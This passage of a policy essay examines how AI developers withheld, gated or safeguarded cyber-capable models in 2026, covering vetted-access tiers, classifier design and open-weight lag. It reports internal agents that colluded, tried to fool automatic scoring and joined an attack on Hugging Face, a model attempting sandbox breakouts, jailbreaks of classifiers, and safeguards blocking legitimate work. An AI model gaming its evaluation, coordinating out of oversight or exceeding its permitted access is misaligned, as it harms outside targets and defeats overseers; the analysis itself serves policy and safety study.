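A rule that nobody outside the company may use the model is also easy to check and hard to bend. Once a developer has a list of approved users, every company that wants to join can argue that it is no riskier than the last one admitted, and the sales staff have an incentive to agree. GovAI thought Anthropic's old public promise to pause had also made deploying a model without adequate protections more harmful to the company's reputation. An actual pause would have been a credible sign that the company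 took the danger seriously. GovAI doubted that a published report would provoke the same reaction, even if it called the risk unacceptable and then justified going ahead.

Finally, a developer that can't sell a model until its safeguards work has a strong reason to finish them. Anthropic says its old policy had this effect, because it built better classifiers against chemical and biological weapons to comply with it. But the prospect of a hold was enough to motivate Anthropic, which had the classifiers ready when it released Claude Opus 4 and never had to hold that model back. An actual hold might motivate a developer less, because its own staff can keep using the model.

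### What everyone else goes without

During a full hold, the hospital engineer in the Heron example can't use the model to check her network. Defenders used Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, which they couldn't have done if Anthropic had admitted only testers. The developer can do some of this work itself. OpenAI, for example, began reporting the two new flaws Astra found to the people who maintain the software. But a developer's staff can only examine software they can access, which doesn't include the private set-up of a hospital in another country.

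Outside researchers also can't check the developer's claims unless the developer invites them in. Some faults show up only in ordinary use. Red-teamers look for attacks that get through, so they are less likely to notice when a safeguard interrupts an accountant working on a spreadsheet. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might stop legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to security, and planned to keep adjusting them after launch. A developer that kept its model from everyone could only guess how often its safeguards would block legitimate work.

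### How long a lead lasts

Withholding a model keeps a dangerous ability away from criminals only until they can get it elsewhere. The most likely source is an open-weight model, because its users can remove the safeguards. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier.

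Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave the scores behind this estimate. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's index of cyber ability. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, from March, scored 157, and its GPT-5.5, from April, scored 162. Mythos Preview, also from April, scored 165. Some of the scores are based on only a few tests.

The six-to-seven-month gap is measured back from October, when Epoch made the comparison. But Z.ai had launched GLM-5.3 in mid-August, at first only for selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The gap between comparable releases was therefore closer to five months.

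Other estimates are similar. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI later compared newer models on three simulated networks in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The Chinese company Moonshot AI had published Kimi's weights in November, five months after Anthropic introduced Mythos 5.

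The value of a hold depends on how long the safeguards take. Suppose an open-weight model as good as Heron will appear in five months. If Heron's developer needs three months to finish its safeguards, a full hold prevents three months of misuse, and the public then gets a protected version two months before anyone can download an unprotected equivalent. If the developer needs nine months, the hold loses most of its value after the fifth month. By then, both the extortionist and the hospital engineer can download the rival model, so releasing Heron would add little risk.

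The developer may not have the full five months, because it can spend several weeks finding out how dangerous its model is. But a full hold might lengthen the lead a little, because rivals couldn't train their own models on Heron's answers.

A commercial lead can be much shorter. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview date from the same month and score within three points of each other on Epoch's index. But if a closed rival has working safeguards, its release of a similar model takes customers from the developer but gives the extortionist little help, so a developer that ends its hold in response is mainly protecting its sales.

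Five months is enough time to repair a lot of software, though some commentators thought the lead had already become too short to matter. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that freely available models had closed the gap. That overstates their progress, because CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, "still significantly less capable" at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

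A full hold delays attackers, but it also keeps the model from defenders who could use it to repair software. When an open-weight equivalent arrives, most software will therefore be about as vulnerable as it was when the hold began. In October 2026, emergency teams struggled to keep up with a rush of critical flaws, including some in the coding platform GitLab. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, described it as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. The rush suggests how much repair work was left, though its timing alone doesn't show that open-weight models caused it.

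This is the most serious objection to a long full hold on a model that is good at hacking. It has less force for biological weapons, where delay helps even if nobody uses the time to fix anything. But the lead is limited there too. The safety nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on both biology and hacking, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the risky tasks in either field.

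### Does it help if only one company pauses?

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it argued that pausing on its own could make the world less safe, because the danger depends on what every leading developer does. If Anthropic stopped to build safeguards and its rivals didn't, it would fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models, and less careful companies would take the lead.

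This argument is much stronger against stopping development than against holding back a finished model. During a full hold, a developer can keep using the model and training its successor. It loses revenue and customers, which eventually affects research, but it doesn't immediately fall behind.

The events of 2026 support this distinction. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April, and OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in the summer. In October, Mantell and Stewart listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as joint leaders on both Epoch's general index and its cyber index. The restriction and the pause were fairly mild tests, though, because neither company shut out all users for long and each had a close rival that was also holding models back. No leading developer has yet stopped by itself for a year, so the effect of doing so is unknown.

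The argument also assumes that Anthropic is more careful than whoever would overtake it. That may be true, but any developer can believe this about itself, and if they all act on it, nobody pauses. GovAI agreed that the problem was real, but pointed out that a company that takes it seriously should be pressing harder for regulation that binds everyone. Amodei's later proposals for legislation partly address this.

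Critics replied that if a company drops a promise just before it becomes hard to keep, the promise was never worth much. I think they are right. Anthropic changed the policy before its models reached the higher levels, not in the middle of a crisis. But a promise to stop matters only when stopping would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew its promise as that situation approached. This is relevant to how far people can trust the company's remaining promises.

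The promise succeeded in getting useful work done early, so they are wrong if they mean that it achieved nothing. It led Anthropic to build classifiers it could afford, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months. There is much less reason to think the promise would ever have stopped a release. GovAI's analysts had already considered a pause unlikely, and the policy allowed an exception if rivals were careless.

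GovAI also described a drawback of any strict stopping rule. If admitting that a model has crossed a threshold means a very expensive pause, the company has a reason not to admit it. Even without lying, a company that badly wants to release a model can persuade itself that the result falls just below the line, because the tests are often ambiguous.

OpenAI's conduct in August is some evidence against this worry. It announced that Astra might be Critical the day after reaching that view, even though doing so meant slowing its own development. But the company could decide for itself when to resume, so it wasn't committing to an indefinite stop. Developers are probably more honest about crossing a threshold when the resulting hold is short and they know what they must do to end it.

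Anthropic's argument is therefore convincing against an indefinite halt by one company, but weak against holding back one model for two or three months, because open-weight developers have recently needed longer than that to catch up.

### The model keeps running inside the company

A full hold does not stop a company from using the model internally. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 report by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argued that companies will use the most advanced systems internally before anyone else gets them, and that this stage had almost no governance. It warned that a company might use a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, to automate AI research and then lose control of the model. The report also warned that a company could gain enormous power from its internal models without outsiders noticing.

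The break-in at Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, showed that internal use can harm outsiders well before anything so dramatic happens. In July 2026 OpenAI was running a routine test of its models' hacking ability. It set tens of thousands of agents, copies of the models working on their own, to attack practice targets, and tried to isolate them from one another. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible, and many of the agents assigned to them started looking for ways to cheat and found a way to communicate.

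METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. It concluded that the agents' main aim was to learn how OpenAI's automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined in anyway.

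Most of this activity came from a model that OpenAI had built for internal research only and the public could not use. Investigators also identified GPT-5.6 Sol. Greenblatt (2026), who took part in the investigation, estimated that Sol was behind roughly 5% of the activity. The public got Sol on 9 July, a day after the agents began using their main message board and two days before the attack on Hugging Face began. Keeping both models from every customer would have made no difference, because the agents were working for OpenAI.

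OpenAI later tested the safeguards then in place on its public models and believes they would have prevented the break-in. If so, the models were more dangerous inside the company than they would have been in public use. When OpenAI recreated the test conditions without those safeguards, Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of trials. Astra, which had further training in respecting security limits, never did.

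So a developer that wants to reduce this kind of risk has to restrict its own use of the model, and OpenAI did some of this after the break-in. It deactivated and encrypted the internal model and blocked its own researchers from using it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. The company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. It also suspended work that let frontier models run code or use internet-connected tools in its research clusters, then checked each project before allowing it to resume.

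OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the security work, and estimated that its new monitoring system used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. The company avoided a complete stop by moving safety and alignment work into the more secure environment first, so the research needed to end the hold could continue while other projects waited.

Outsiders usually can't tell whether a company is taking such precautions. The Decoder reported that METR had documented dozens more cases of misbehaving agents across all the major AI companies. METR wanted companies to log these incidents and investigate the worst, ideally with independent researchers involved.

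The Hugging Face investigation was a step in this direction, but OpenAI controlled much of it. Three investigators spent six days at the company, which chose the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information from their report. METR says the report notes any redaction important to its conclusions. There were over a thousand very long transcripts, so the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. They did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. They also did not cover the use of similar message boards, during training since May, by the agents under investigation, or those agents' continued access to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

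## How does access for vetted users work?

A developer that gives vetted users access to a dangerous model usually removes some of the safeguards that would block their work and keeps records of what they do. Anthropic and OpenAI built the two main systems in 2026. Anthropic chose about 50 organisations and gave them a model that the public could not use. OpenAI let anyone apply, and gave people who passed an identity check more freedom with models it already sold. By December the two systems were much alike, as both had an entry level that individuals could join and stricter rules for more dangerous work.

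### Why Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview widely on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage the company's own systems. On 7 April Anthropic announced that it did not plan to release the model generally. It restricted the model because of its hacking ability. In the system card, the testing report that accompanies a new model, Anthropic confirmed that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction. It judged the catastrophic risks covered by that policy to be low.

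The strongest evidence came from real software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in a few weeks the model found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. Willison quoted Anthropic's description of an attack in which the model combined four flaws to escape the browser's and operating system's sandboxes, which are closed-off areas that limit the damage a hostile program can do.

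Results in controlled tests were more mixed. On CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks where a model must reproduce a known flaw from a short description, Mythos Preview succeeded 83% of the time, against 67% for Claude Opus 4.6. It was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than 10 hours. But the simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model failed on another one that imitated industrial control systems. It also found no new way to escape a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

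Mythos Preview wrote 181 working exploits on the Firefox test, but this jump was narrower than it looks. Anthropic ran the test without the browser's own sandbox, and almost every success relied on the same two flaws. These limits matter for judging whether the model could break into a well-defended bank, but they do little to weaken the case for holding it back, because an extortionist can choose among the many organisations with weak defences.

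*Claude Mythos*, a post by the blogger thezvi, describes Anthropic's model as the first since GPT-2 that its developer initially withheld from the public entirely. The worry about GPT-2 was vague, but Anthropic could point to specific flaws in specific programs. Willison noted that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to create buzz, but he thought the caution was justified and accepted not having access himself.

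A critical post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, argued that Anthropic broke a different part of its policy, which requires it to publish an analysis when it publicly deploys a significantly more capable model. Anthropic published one on 7 April, but many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. Whether it was late depends on whether the partners' use counted as public deployment. The system card doesn't settle this, because Anthropic writes in one place that the model "has not been released" and in another that it is the most cyber-capable model "we have released".

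### Project Glasswing

Anthropic named the restricted programme Project Glasswing and announced twelve launch partners, including itself. The others were the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom; the technology companies Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services; the networking and security firms Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the nonprofit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Maintainers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, could apply through a separate scheme.

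Partners could look for flaws in their own software and in open-source code, test finished programs without seeing the source code, and run penetration tests, which are authorised attacks meant to reveal weaknesses. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. After that, partners would pay $25 per million tokens sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. Partners agreed to share what they learned as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

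The main difference from an ordinary release was in the safeguards. Classifiers sorted suspicious use into three groups: work that is almost never innocent, such as writing a computer worm; work that is sometimes innocent but dangerous, such as writing exploits; and work that is usually innocent, such as looking for flaws. In a public model, Anthropic planned to block everything in the first group and most of the second. For Glasswing partners, it blocked none of the three and used the classifiers only to monitor use. Separate classifiers for chemical and biological weapons stayed on. After admitting a partner, Anthropic therefore relied on the partner's honesty and on its own ability to notice misuse quickly.

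On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company looked for organisations whose code others depend on. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet security requirements before getting the model. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had also received access.

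Choosing members by how many people an attack on them would affect makes sense when places are few, but it means a regional hospital will never reach the top of the list. Anthropic acknowledged in the June announcement that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Glasswing had about 200 members, well under 1% of that number.

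### Anthropic's verification programmes

Outsiders could already apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, but it covered only the weaker Opus and Sonnet models and had a single level of access. On 6 October, Anthropic added Mythos 5.1 to the programme and divided it into three tiers. Glasswing's members move into the highest tier.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
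|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Additional work allowed | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Penetration tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and flight software |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though demand has caused delays | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

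Suppose the hospital engineer from the Heron example wants to use Mythos in December 2026. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the hospital applies once, through an administrator of its account. It gives its legal name, address and registration number, describes its security work, and verifies the identity of the person applying. It must also use multi-factor login and replace its access keys at least every seven days. If Anthropic approves the hospital, the administrator chooses which staff get access.

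The engineer could then use Mythos to investigate an intrusion or confirm that a flaw is real. For a full penetration test, the hospital would need Red Team Access. It would have to provide evidence of a security programme, name its testing team and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It would also need to prove the team's skill, for example with testers' professional certificates or a redacted report from an earlier test. Anthropic asks for background checks and company-controlled devices at this level, but accepts the hospital's own statement that they are in place. If the hospital uses outside testers, their firm has to apply instead.

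Every tier forbids mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (which knock a service offline by flooding it with traffic), physical damage, extortion and election interference. Members need separate approval to use their access to serve customers. Anthropic approves services in which a security firm's own staff run the model and the customer sees only the finished result. It also approves some defensive products that don't let customers direct the model. It doesn't yet accept products that customers can prompt freely.

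Serving customers without approval is grounds for removal. Anthropic says it may also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. An organisation that exceeds its user limit loses access in every workspace until it removes the extra users. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

Members must accept Anthropic's usual 30-day data retention for Mythos models, and Anthropic staff can review conversations that an automated system has flagged. But Anthropic says that organisations already allowed to use Claude without having their data stored can, for now, keep that exemption for Mythos 5.2. Without the stored data, the company loses much of its ability to look for patterns after an incident.

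The planned replacement is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Customers will store the data in cloud systems they control, and automated monitoring will run on it there. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that the customer will also do any human review by default. That should work well against a stolen account or a rogue employee, but less well if the person misusing the model also runs the customer's security team.

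Anthropic developed a separate programme for biology, the Life Sciences Verification Program, with the US government. It lets approved scientists use Mythos for professional research that the public version, Fable, passes to a weaker model. Approval for security work doesn't cover biology. OpenAI's counterpart, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, seems narrower than its cyber programme. It admits only select institutions that have service agreements with OpenAI, and OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls first.

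### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, two months before Glasswing. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that a request to find flaws in code can be worded identically whether the user wants to repair the code or attack it. Safeguards against attackers had been getting in the way of honest security work, so OpenAI offered to relax them for people it could identify. Individuals sent a photo of a government ID, which the company Persona processed, according to Willison (2026). Teams that needed still more permissive models could ask to join an invitation-only programme.

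A week after Anthropic announced Glasswing, OpenAI said it was expanding its own programme for vetted users to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer security requests and can analyse compiled software without the source code. OpenAI at first limited the model to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

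GPT-5.5-Cyber followed on 7 May, in a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. It was hardly more capable than the ordinary GPT-5.5, because OpenAI had mainly trained it to refuse less. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows the difference using a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. The ordinary model refused to write an exploit and offered safer help, such as a scanner that would detect the flaw. With Trusted Access, the same model wrote a working exploit and a vulnerable test server to try it on. It refused when asked to run the exploit against a live website, whereas GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a program to do so.

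The request in the last example named a website but included no proof that the user was allowed to attack it. OpenAI's rules permit tests only on systems that the user owns or has explicit permission to test. The model can't easily check this, so at the most permissive level, preventing misuse depends heavily on having approved the right person.

Applicants tell OpenAI about their organisation, its security skills and the work they want to do. Approved users may not resell their access, pass other people's requests through it or build it into a product for customers. Otherwise, people OpenAI hadn't checked could use the model through an approved company. Approval alone doesn't entitle users to have OpenAI keep no records, and buying a contract doesn't guarantee access to the most permissive model. The programme's overview lists many prohibitions but no procedure for removing a member.

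In August OpenAI reorganised access under its Daybreak programme. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders GPT-5.6 Sol without the outer safeguards that screen security requests. Daybreak Red gives them GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained both to refuse less and to do better at some specialised tasks. Both are open to individuals as well as organisations. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each version completed requests for advanced work such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together:

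| Version | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the outer safeguards made almost no difference on this test, because the model's own training still led it to refuse. The test shows that nearly all of the additional offensive help comes with Red, which is where careful vetting matters most. It covers only risky requests, so it doesn't measure how useful Blue is for everyday defence. OpenAI also required hardware security keys for every individual account from 1 September, which makes accounts harder to steal.

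OpenAI has since relaxed its ban on passing access to others, but only for chosen partners. Axios reported in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) that companies including Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks are allowed to use the models in security products and client work. OpenAI says its engineers help partners build and test these services, including the safeguards.

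### A short list or an open application

OpenAI argued in April that it was neither practical nor appropriate to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. Its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that the risk depends on the user as well as the model, so a developer should look for evidence that a user is trustworthy, using clear criteria that it can increasingly apply automatically. Otherwise, access goes to organisations the developer happens to know. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity (Axios, *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*).

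One objection to vetting thousands of people is that each would be vetted less carefully. A passport doesn't show what someone intends to do, and a criminal may be using an honest person's account. The overall risk also grows with the number of members. Suppose each member has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of misusing the model or letting someone else do so. If these failures are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is about 5% with 50 members, 18% with 200 and over 99% with 5,000. Looser checks would probably raise the risk per member as well.

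This calculation makes the short list look safer than it is, because a member such as Microsoft has many employees and any user can be the weak point. It also gives every failure the same weight, although a thief who gets into a Daybreak Blue account gains much less than one who gets into Red. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the checks are not expected to prevent all misuse and are meant to work alongside the remaining safeguards.

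OpenAI's programme is also less open in practice than its argument suggests. *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (OpenAI, 2026) lists the first 17 organisations in the expanded programme. Most are large banks and technology or security companies, and five were also among Glasswing's launch partners. One factor OpenAI considers is an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem, which is hard to measure objectively and favours well-known firms.

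Researchers had proposed ways of controlling access before these programmes existed. Toby Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, argued that developers should let people use a model through a controlled interface instead of giving them copies they could modify. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, applied similar thinking to hacking in *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), describing three approaches: promoting access to a capability, managing access, and denying access by default. Even under the strictest approach, the institute wanted developers to give defenders an advantage. Glasswing began close to denial by default, with exceptions for a few defenders. Anthropic's three tiers and OpenAI's Daybreak are forms of managed access.

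A short list of users seems right for the first weeks, when the developer knows little about the model and can watch every user closely. It also suits biology, where one failure could be catastrophic and relatively few people need the dangerous abilities. For hacking, a short list becomes hard to justify after a few months, because far more organisations have flaws to fix than a developer can choose by hand. Both companies now check many people lightly for defensive work and a few people thoroughly for offensive work, which is a sensible compromise.

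### Who gets left out

Small security firms have the most difficulty with the upper tiers. A penetration-testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof can get Red Team Access from Anthropic only if it has been registered for at least a year and has at least two certified testers. A skilled consultant who works alone can't qualify. Independent researchers can get only Defense Access from Anthropic, while OpenAI also accepts individuals for Daybreak Red.

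Anthropic mainly provides the model's results without giving access to the model itself. Since August, customers on its Enterprise plan have been able to use a product called Claude Security, in which Mythos 5 scans their code and returns a list of flaws and suggested repairs. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much safer than direct access because users can't steer the model towards an attack. That is true, but a detailed report of a flaw is also useful to an attacker, especially when the same code runs on other people's machines. The product is meant for code the customer owns, so safety still depends partly on customers following the rules.

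Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and other people's use of AI can create work for them whether or not they have access themselves. Willison quoted Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer tool curl, as saying that he was spending hours a day on security reports in April. Many of the reports were good, but someone still had to read them and write the fixes.

Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security groups in April and announced a fund of $35 million in credits in August. OpenAI works with the security firm Trail of Bits on a scheme where experts check the model's findings before maintainers act on them. By the autumn, the scheme had covered 65 projects and produced 661 repairs, of which maintainers had accepted 458, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak*. These checks probably help an overworked volunteer more than a free account would. OpenAI is also offering $1 billion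 in subsidised access over six months to local governments, infrastructure operators, community banks, nonprofits and maintainers.

Defenders outside the United States depend partly on the US government for access. When Anthropic introduced Mythos 5.1 in September, only some US organisations could use it, and the company was working with the government to widen access. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists reasons for refusing applicants, including the laws where the applicant operates and the risk that someone could force the applicant to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These concerns are reasonable, but they can exclude a hospital because of the country it is in, even though its patients are no less vulnerable to extortion than patients elsewhere.

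By April, OpenAI was pitching GPT-5.4-Cyber to allied governments and had briefed members of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reported that government applicants went through the same vetting as commercial customers.

Being left out also has a commercial cost. In June, *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (Axios, 2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. A security company with access can find flaws that its competitors miss and advertise the fact. The developers also have a commercial interest in who gets access, since they sell their own security products and earn money from the customers they approve. None of this shows that they have chosen unfairly, but it is a good reason to involve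 somebody else in the decision. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run large security projects like Glasswing. In December it was still approving members itself, with the US government's help for the highest tier.

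## Can a model be released with its dangerous abilities blocked?

Yes, a developer can do this if it runs the model on its own computers and is willing to block many harmless requests too. In June 2026 Anthropic gave the public a model at least as good at hacking as the one it had withheld in April, with safety classifiers that pass dangerous requests to a weaker model. But this kind of restriction leaves the dangerous ability in the weights, where a thief could get at it. A developer can instead try to remove the ability, but the most durable method has to start before training and also takes the ability away from defenders.

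### One model under two names

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners. The two models have identical weights, but Mythos 5 runs without the cyber safeguards. Fable 5 has new classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the development of frontier AI models, and distillation, which means training a rival model on Fable's answers. By the launch, Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the public for nine weeks. In the month before the launch, it doubled the number of people working on the cyber safeguards by moving staff from other teams.

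Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September update, Fable 5.1, describes the two stages of the cyber check. The first is a probe, a simple detector that monitors the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. It screens all traffic and sends anything that looks related to cybersecurity to the second stage, a separate language model trained to recognise harmful exchanges. The system combines the two results to decide whether to block the conversation. Anthropic trained the second stage on examples of forbidden exchanges, including versions altered to resemble jailbreaks and attacks written by automated red-teamers. It gave extra weight to long tasks that Fable 5.1 carries out by itself, because these make large-scale abuse possible.

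Suppose the statistics student from the Heron example asks Fable to check a regression. The probe finds nothing, and Fable answers. Then the hospital engineer asks for an exploit for a flaw in the hospital's booking system. The probe passes her request to the classifier, which blocks it. In Anthropic's own apps, Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, answers instead, and a notice tells her which model replied. If she reaches Fable through software that the hospital built, the request fails by default and returns a reason, but the hospital's programmers can have Opus 4.8 answer there too (Fable 5 system card, Anthropic, 2026).

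Anthropic also hands an extortionist's high-risk requests from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reports that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete them. When Anthropic turned off this handover and blocked the answers instead, Fable 5 made no progress on its cyber tests, though nobody tried to evade the classifiers in those runs.

Anthropic reported at launch that the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. In the rest, users got essentially the full performance of Mythos 5. The blog post *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* defends this arrangement by pointing out that the public was never going to get Mythos, so without it users would in practice have had Opus all the time instead of 5% of the time. That is a good answer to the student, but not to the engineer.

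One of the safeguards originally worked in secret. If a request looked like frontier AI development, Fable 5 would give less effective help, for example because the system had altered the prompt, without telling the user or handing the request over. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to the announcement quoted by Willison (2026). Willison believed it was the first time the company had announced silent interventions of this kind. By 11 June Anthropic had replaced the secret limits with a handover to Opus. This was a clear improvement, because users can't report a mistake or take their question elsewhere if they don't know that a safeguard has weakened the answer.

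At this launch, Anthropic began keeping data from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, even when customers used the models through other companies' cloud services. It promised not to train models on the stored data and to log every time an employee looked at it. The data helps Anthropic expose misuse and find harmless requests that the classifiers wrongly blocked.

### What the testers found

Before launch, Anthropic paid outsiders to attack the classifiers, and they found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. Specialist red-teaming firms also failed to find one that worked on long tasks, but Britain's AISI made progress towards one in a brief testing period. Fable 5 complied with none of the single requests another partner sent for help with planning cyberattacks, writing exploits and avoiding detection, including those disguised with 30 published jailbreak techniques.

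Anthropic also ran an automated attacker that had 400 turns to complete a short hacking task and could rewind the conversation whenever the classifiers blocked it. Fable 5 resisted it better than Anthropic's earlier public models did. Most of the tasks were simple, some no harder than encrypting files on a remote server. Anthropic had not seen a jailbreak succeed on more complex and realistic tasks.

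These results are good, but 1,000 hours is a short time once a model is public. If 10,000 people each spend six minutes trying to break the safeguards, they match the paid testers' total. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak. It aims to make the remaining ones so slow and difficult to find that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale, which is one reason it wants the stored records.

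### The safety margin

Classifiers make most of their mistakes on borderline requests. If Anthropic set its cyber classifier to start blocking exactly where requests become dangerous, some dangerous ones would get through. It therefore also blocks a band of requests that are probably harmless, and allows only those that look very clearly safe. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this band the safety margin. The margin was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and Anthropic knew this would frustrate users.

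The margin also weakens jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks unlock only one particular behaviour. A trick that makes a request look slightly safer than it is may unlock only something inside the margin, such as routine debugging that the classifier would otherwise block. To get a working chain of exploits, an attacker would need a much more powerful trick that gets past the whole margin.

Within days of Fable 5's launch, researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Their report led the US government to impose restrictions that took Fable 5 offline until 1 July. Anthropic tested other models and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. It also found that every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku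 4.5, one of its weakest. If so, the jailbreak added almost no risk beyond what other models already posed. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion because its best product was offline, but it reported that the government's testers at CAISI also considered the safeguards very strong.

Even so, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. It also wrongly flagged more requests during ordinary coding and debugging. This is a problem for the idea of a safety margin. A developer should be able to tolerate small breaches of the margin, because the requests inside it are probably harmless. But if a government or a newspaper treats every breach as a failure of the safeguards, the developer has to prevent even small breaches, and the easiest way to do that is to block more harmless requests.

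### When is a stricter classifier worth it?

Suppose Heron, the imaginary hacking model, receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its developer can choose between two classifiers. The first catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest. The stricter one catches 99.9% and wrongly blocks 5%.

| | First classifier | Stricter classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | 990 | 999 |
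| Harmful requests missed | 10 | 1 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 19,980 | 49,950 |

Most blocked requests are harmless because harmful ones are so rare. About one blocked request in 21 is harmful with the first classifier, and about one in 51 with the stricter one. The stricter classifier catches nine more harmful requests but blocks 29,970 more harmless ones, or 3,330 for each additional harmful request it catches.

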